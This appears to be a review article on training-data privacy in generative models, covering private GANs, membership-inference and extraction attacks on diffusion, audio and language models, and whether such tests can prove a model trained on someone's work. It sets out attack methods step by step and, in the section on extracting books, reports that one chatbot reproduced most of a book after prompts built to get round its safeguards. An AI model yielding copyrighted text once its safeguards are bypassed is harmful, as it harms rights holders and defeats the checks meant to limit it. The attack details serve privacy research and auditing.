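### Training on data that stay with their owners

Each discriminator trains only on its own subset of the data, so the subsets can stay on different devices. In the federated version of GS-WGAN, each user's device keeps a discriminator and a central server keeps the generator. The server sends generated images to a random device, which clips the upstream gradients and adds noise before returning them. The server never receives an unprotected gradient, so users don't have to trust it with their data. In this version, the guarantee covers everything a user contributed, not just one image.

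Chen and colleagues tested GS-WGAN on handwritten letters and digits grouped by writer, using a task that researchers at Google had proposed. In the task, an engineer suspects that software on some devices is inverting the brightness of images but isn't allowed to look at them. They trained one generator on data from 2,136 users suspected of having the fault, of whom 1,720 had it, and another on data from users believed to be unaffected. The fault was clearly visible in the first generator's output.

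Fritz and his co-authors also compared GS-WGAN with Google's method, Fed-Avg GAN, which sends gradients for all the discriminator's parameters. GS-WGAN sends only images and their gradients, and needed about 150 kilobytes per update, compared with 39 megabytes for Fed-Avg GAN. It produced better images and tolerated ten times as much noise.

The experiment shows that GS-WGAN can reveal a software fault with little communication, but it provides no meaningful proof of privacy. GS-WGAN's ε in this test was about 599, some ten thousand times lower than Fed-Avg GAN's. But e^599 is about 10^260, so the bound would allow an attack to identify every user with practically no false accusations. The δ of 0.00115 is also too large, at about one divided by the 866 users in the quality comparison. An algorithm that published one random user's data in full could satisfy differential privacy with such a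 δ.

### Better private generators

DP-SGD, the approach that GS-WGAN set out to replace, has since improved. In *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023), Alex Bie, Gautam Kamath and Guojun Zhang argue that DP-SGD had done poorly on GANs because its noise slows the discriminator's learning, which lets the generator get too far ahead. Their main remedy is to give the discriminator more steps for each generator step. Generator steps are post-processing, so their number doesn't affect the privacy guarantee. With this change and larger batches, DP-SGD outperformed the other ways of making GANs private, including GS-WGAN's.

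Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DPImageBench*, reran GS-WGAN alongside eleven other methods. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of classifiers trained on the synthetic images at ε = 10:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | 75.3 | 56.7 | 21.3 | 58.9 |
| DP-GAN | 92.7 | 70.3 | 30.5 | 79.6 |
| DPDM | 97.7 | 85.6 | 36.8 | 79.5 |
| PrivImage | 97.8 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.9 |

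CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Camelyon contains images of lymph-node tissue with and without cancer, so guessing whether an image shows cancer would be right about half the time. DP-GAN applies DP-SGD to the discriminator. DPDM and PrivImage are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A diffusion model has no discriminator, so DP-SGD can train it directly. DPDM also reuses each training image at several noise levels and averages the resulting gradients before clipping, which makes training more stable without weakening the privacy guarantee.

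GS-WGAN does worse than both diffusion models on every dataset in the table, and on MNIST it does better than only one other method. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GS-WGAN, because Gong and colleagues trained it for 2,000 steps instead of 20,000 and set the clipping bound to 2 instead of 1. They warn that their results may differ from the original ones. But even the 0.80 accuracy that Chen and colleagues reported on MNIST is far below DPDM's.

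PrivImage also pretrains on public photographs that resemble the private ones. This explains its large lead on CIFAR-10, where DPDM reaches 36.8% without any public data. Hospitals may not have a suitable public collection for a rare disease. Larger images are also still a problem. On celebrity faces, average accuracy across the methods fell from 84% at 32 × 32 pixels to 66% at 128 × 128.

Gong and colleagues also found that researchers had evaluated GS-WGAN and several other methods using whichever version of each classifier scored best on the real test images. This inflates the measured accuracy and uses private data in a way the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. In their rerun, correcting this flaw lowered GS-WGAN's accuracy on MNIST from 77.8% to 75.3%, so it explains little of the gap to newer methods.

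### Proofs and code

Gong and colleagues measured image quality in the benchmark but ran no attacks, so they relied on each method's privacy proof. Such proofs can be wrong. Gong and colleagues left out the diffusion method DP-Promise because they concluded it does not strictly satisfy differential privacy. In their survey, Chen and colleagues reject the guarantee of another method, DP-GEN, because DP-GEN can only output combinations of its private training records.

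Faulty code can also break a privacy guarantee, even when the proof is correct. PATE-GAN, a well-known private GAN, trains many "teacher" discriminators on separate parts of the data and lets them vote on whether a generated record looks real. The algorithm adds noise to the votes and trains a "student" discriminator on them, and only the student guides the generator. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Replicating PATE-GAN* (2024), Georgi Ganev, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro examined six public implementations, some by the method's inventors. All six leaked more than their stated ε allowed, and none reproduced the accuracy in the original paper.

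These audits did not cover GS-WGAN's code, which is public. An auditor could test it with the white-box attack from GAN-Leaks.

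## Training-data leakage in large diffusion and language models

By 2023, diffusion models had overtaken GANs as the leading image generators. *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Chen, Grossklags and Fritz, 2023) applied the approach of GAN-Leaks to diffusion models.

### Testing a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from real images to which the developers have added noise. The noisy version of an image x₀ at step t is

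x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so x_t goes from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise in x_t, which amounts to estimating the clean image. To generate a new picture, the model runs the steps in reverse from pure noise. Zhu and colleagues' models mostly took 4,000 steps.

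To test whether a diffusion model was trained on an image, an attacker can add noise to the image and let the model remove it. This avoids the search for a latent code that GAN-Leaks needed. The noising formula is public and fixed rather than learned, so developers can't withhold it as they can a GAN's discriminator. Diffusion training also minimises the error on each training image directly, unlike GAN training.

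The attacker can measure a separate error at every denoising step, the squared distance between the model's estimate and the original image. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, training images became recognisable about halfway through denoising, while other images took up to three quarters of the steps. By the end, the model had reconstructed both well, so an attack that uses only the final result misses much of the difference between them.

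Zhu and colleagues drop the noisiest quarter of the steps. The errors at those steps are the largest, so they would dominate any total, but they are the least informative because x_t contains almost nothing of the original image. With 20,000 training faces from CelebA, dropping these steps raised the AUC of the attack on the model's parameters from 0.77 to 0.98.

Many online services let users set the number of denoising steps and so reveal intermediate images. An attacker with only this access still reached an AUC above 0.95 on the 20,000 CelebA faces. The best comparable result against a GAN was 0.61, even though that attacker had the generator's parameters. Members and non-members were drawn at random from the same collection, so the CelebA result is good evidence of leakage.

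### Membership or just a different dataset?

Zhu and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5, two public text-to-image models. The attack had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.74, and it found 24% and 26% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That would be a serious leak for a model trained on a huge web collection.

However, the members came from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and the non-members came from COCO-2017, a collection of photographs. Zhu and colleagues considered the two similar, but if Stable Diffusion reconstructs typical LAION pictures better than typical COCO pictures, the attack will appear to work even on LAION pictures that were never in the training data. Duan, Kong and colleagues used the same two sources in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) and identified about 18% of members at a 1% false-positive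 rate.

Later work confirmed that this kind of mismatch matters. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) easily separated members from non-members in two earlier test setups by comparing numerical summaries of image content, without any membership attack. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) built a better-matched test. They took non-members from a part of LAION with captions translated into English and filtered the members to resemble those non-members.

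In *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using non-members from the same translated collection. The best attack had an AUC of 0.64 and found 4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while Duan and colleagues' attack found 2.7%. Rao and colleagues did not rerun Zhu and colleagues' attack, but that attack's result on Stable Diffusion now needs a matched test before it can be treated as a measure of leakage.

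Even the 0.64 may be partly due to mismatch. In the same test, a simple attack based on denoising error had an AUC of 0.37, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Members had higher errors than non-members, although training should lower a member's error, so the two sets of images probably still differed in difficulty.

### Dataset size, repetition and model size

GAN-Leaks found that smaller training sets leak more, and diffusion models show the same pattern. These are Zhu and colleagues' results on CelebA for an attacker who sees intermediate images:

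| Training faces | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 51% |
| 30,000 | 0.91 | 34% |
| 40,000 | 0.69 | 6% |

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, also found that their attacks on models of faces and medical images were less effective when the training sets were larger. But GAN-Leaks warns only about training sets below 10,000 records, and that threshold is too low for diffusion models, since a model trained on 30,000 faces was still highly vulnerable.

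The number of times a model is trained on each image probably matters as well. Small research models are often trained for thousands of passes over their data, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained for less than one pass over the LAION images that these studies use as members. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller collection, again involves repeated passes. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 416 Pokémon pictures, 2,500 COCO photographs and 10,000 Flickr photographs. At a 1% false-positive rate, their attack found 70%, 52% and 6% of the members, respectively. A company that fine-tunes a public model on a few hundred private photographs therefore exposes them far more than the original developers exposed a typical web image.

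A large dataset doesn't protect its members if the model is large enough. In *ICAS*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested autoregressive image models, which turn a picture into a series of tokens and predict them in order. All were trained on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. In the VAR family, the AUC rose from 0.68 for the smallest model to 0.999 for the largest. The non-members came from ImageNet's validation set, so they probably differ from the members much less than COCO images differ from LAION images. The rise with model size limits the GAN-Leaks finding, because the number of training records is a poor guide to leakage without the model's size and training schedule.

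### What the attacker can see

Diffusion models still leak more to attackers who have more access. With 5,000 training faces, Zhu and colleagues' attack on intermediate images was essentially perfect. An attacker who saw only finished images could train a second diffusion model on them and attack that model instead, with an AUC of 0.82. The nearest-sample test from GAN-Leaks did much worse, with AUCs of 0.59 and 0.62 on two diffusion models.

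The same nearest-sample test gave 0.51 and 0.57 for two GANs trained on the same faces. Both results are much closer to 0.61 than 0.95 is, so a large part of the diffusion models' apparent weakness comes from what attackers can measure during denoising.

Hiding some of that information helps only a little. With 5,000 faces, suppressing three quarters of the intermediate images did not weaken the attack. Hiding the noise schedule, which sets ᾱ_t at each step, lowered the AUC when the attacker guessed the schedule wrong, to 0.91 with 5,000 faces and 0.65 with 20,000. But few schedules are in common use, so an attacker can try them all.

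Fine-tuned models can leak a great deal even through finished images. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, exploit the fact that Stable Diffusion's noisiest training images still contain the original at about 7% of its strength. The model therefore learns to use faint traces of a picture in its starting noise. The attack has these steps:

1. Use the public base model to convert the image in question into starting noise that retains traces of it.
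2. Give this noise and the image's caption to the fine-tuned model.
3. Call the image a member if the output resembles it closely.

The attack reached an AUC of 0.90 and identified 22% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. It requires an interface that accepts the user's own starting noise, much as one GAN-Leaks attack requires control of the latent code. Because the base model is public, the attacker does not need to search for that code.

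### Calibration on large models

Of the three GAN-Leaks findings, the value of calibration has the strongest support. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, published in October 2026, apply it to fine-tuned models by comparing the error L before and after fine-tuning:

score = log L(fine-tuned model) − log L(original model)

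The experiments used Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Pokémon, COCO and Flickr images. In the COCO test, the two log errors had a correlation of 0.989, so nearly all the variation between images was due to their difficulty, and subtracting one error from the other removed this effect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the calibrated attack found 97% to 99.8% of members on the three datasets, while an earlier attack that also used the captions found 44% to 65%.

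The original model is an excellent reference for attacking a fine-tuned model because the two differ only in the fine-tuning. GAN-Leaks had to use a separate GAN trained on other faces. But no reference this close exists for the original model's own training data.

For cases without an earlier model, Joseph and Hoshen calibrate across denoising steps. They measure noise by λ, the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, and compare the error at one level with the errors at a noisier and a cleaner level:

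score = log L(λ) − ½ · [log L(λ − 2.5) + log L(λ + 2.5)]

An image with twice the error of another at all three levels gets the same score, because the extra log 2 cancels. Memorisation lowers the error mainly at the middle level, so members tend to score lower. On CIFAR-10, the attack found 62% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, twice as many as the best earlier attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which had twice as many training images, it found 12%.

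These models were trained for about 4,000 passes over their data. Joseph and Hoshen did not test the method on Stable Diffusion's original training images. The attacker must also be able to query the model at chosen noise levels, which is not possible through an interface that returns only finished images.

Yu and colleagues use a similar idea for autoregressive image models. They compare each token's probability with and without the image's class label, so each image serves as its own reference. On the largest VAR model, their attack had an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.78 for an attack that used the plain prediction error.

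The best evidence on language models comes from *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Its first author, Jamie Hayes, also led the work on LOGAN. Hayes and co-authors trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checked which group the target model's loss resembled. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

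This attack clearly did better than guessing, unlike many attacks that need less compute, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. For many individual texts, the result depended so much on the randomness of training that it was no more reliable than a coin flip. Calibration therefore helps on language models too, but it doesn't make the test dependable for a single text. Few outsiders could also afford to train reference models as large as a leading commercial model.

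### Testing a whole dataset

A signal too weak to identify one record can still reveal that a model trained on a collection. Suppose members score d standard deviations higher than non-members on average. Comparing n suspected members with n non-members gives a test statistic of about

t ≈ d · √(n/2)

If the scores are bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to d ≈ 0.18. A single record then provides almost no evidence, but averaging over about 340 records in each group reduces the random variation enough for t to reach 2.33, a value that chance alone would exceed only 1% of the time.

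Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tried both kinds of test on four models, with each model's training and test data as members and non-members:

| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one record | Records needed for the dataset test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
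| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |

The formula roughly predicts the numbers they found for AudioLDM2 and TANGO, but AudioGen needed many more. Proboszcz and colleagues note that most of these requirements exceed what an individual artist is likely to own, while a record label could meet them.

The test is valid only if both sets come from the same distribution, because averaging also magnifies differences unrelated to membership. If an artist compares published songs with unreleased demos, a slight difference in recording quality can produce as large a t value as real membership would, and adding more songs makes the false result look more certain.

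### Extracting training text

Membership inference tests a text the attacker already has, whereas extraction makes the model produce the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce such passages more than half the time, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. To reproduce a passage that often, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, which is very unlikely for a long passage of original prose it has never seen.

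Commercial chatbots can also reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues started with a short passage and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced up to 96% of a book, but only after prompts designed to get around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue. These results limit the GAN-Leaks finding on access, because an ordinary chat interface may be enough to extract heavily memorised text.

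Extraction can succeed where membership inference does poorly. The AUC of a membership inference attack averages over all texts, most of which appear in a language model's training data once or a few times, while a famous novel may appear in many copies and quotations. A model might reproduce that novel almost completely and still have about the same error on a typical blog post from its training data as on one outside it. Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails, if training on a text lowers the model's error measurably but not enough for the model to reproduce the text. The failure of one attack therefore does not rule out the success of the other.

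### A language model with a privacy guarantee

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, much stronger than the ε of 10 in GS-WGAN. Under this guarantee, no attack with a 1% false-positive rate can find more than 7.4% of the protected units. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents and found no detectable memorisation of the text that followed.

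The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person or a document. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 100 sequences, so the guarantee for the whole novel weakens in proportion, to an ε of about 200, which is too high to be a useful limit. The guarantee also weakens for a fact about someone that appears on many web pages.

The privacy guarantee greatly reduces the model's ability. VaultGemma answers about 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without the guarantee. On a harder set of multiple-choice science questions, VaultGemma scores 26%, barely above guessing, while Gemma 3 1B scores 38%. Google puts VaultGemma's overall ability at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier.

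### Membership tests as evidence

Developers collect images from the web without checking every licence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their attack could serve as a membership test, helping artists find out whether a model was trained on their work.

A weak test can't prove that, however. The best attack on Stable Diffusion in Rao and colleagues' matched test found 4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by about four. If the odds were even beforehand, the accusation still has about a one-in-five chance of being false. Joseph and Hoshen point out that a negative result proves nothing either, because the attack misses many members.

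Jie Zhang and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To prove that a model trained on a work, one must know how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had not. Nobody outside the company that built a large model can retrain it without the work to measure this rate, and non-members chosen afterwards may differ from the work in date, style or popularity. Tests for whether a model trained on a whole dataset have the same problem.

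A developer can prove that a model was stolen more easily than an artist can prove that a model was trained on their work. In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) have the developer keep part of the training data secret and test whether a suspect model has memorised it. They argue that a low error on one image proves little, and require a result on the whole set that would occur by chance less than once in a million. If the secret set has 5,000 images and the test has a 1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 50 images by chance, and 100 would be ample evidence. The developer knows what the original model trained on and can hold back similar images to set the threshold. An artist usually has no such comparison data.

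Zhang and colleagues suggest that creators prepare evidence before they publish. A photographer could generate 1,000 random codes, hide one chosen at random in a published work and keep the other 999 secret. A test for training data would later rank all the codes by how strongly they appear to have been in a model's training set. If the model never trained on the work, the published code is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that it ranks first and leads to a false accusation is one in a thousand. For work already online, they regard extraction as sound evidence, provided the model reproduces a passage too long and specific to have arisen by chance.
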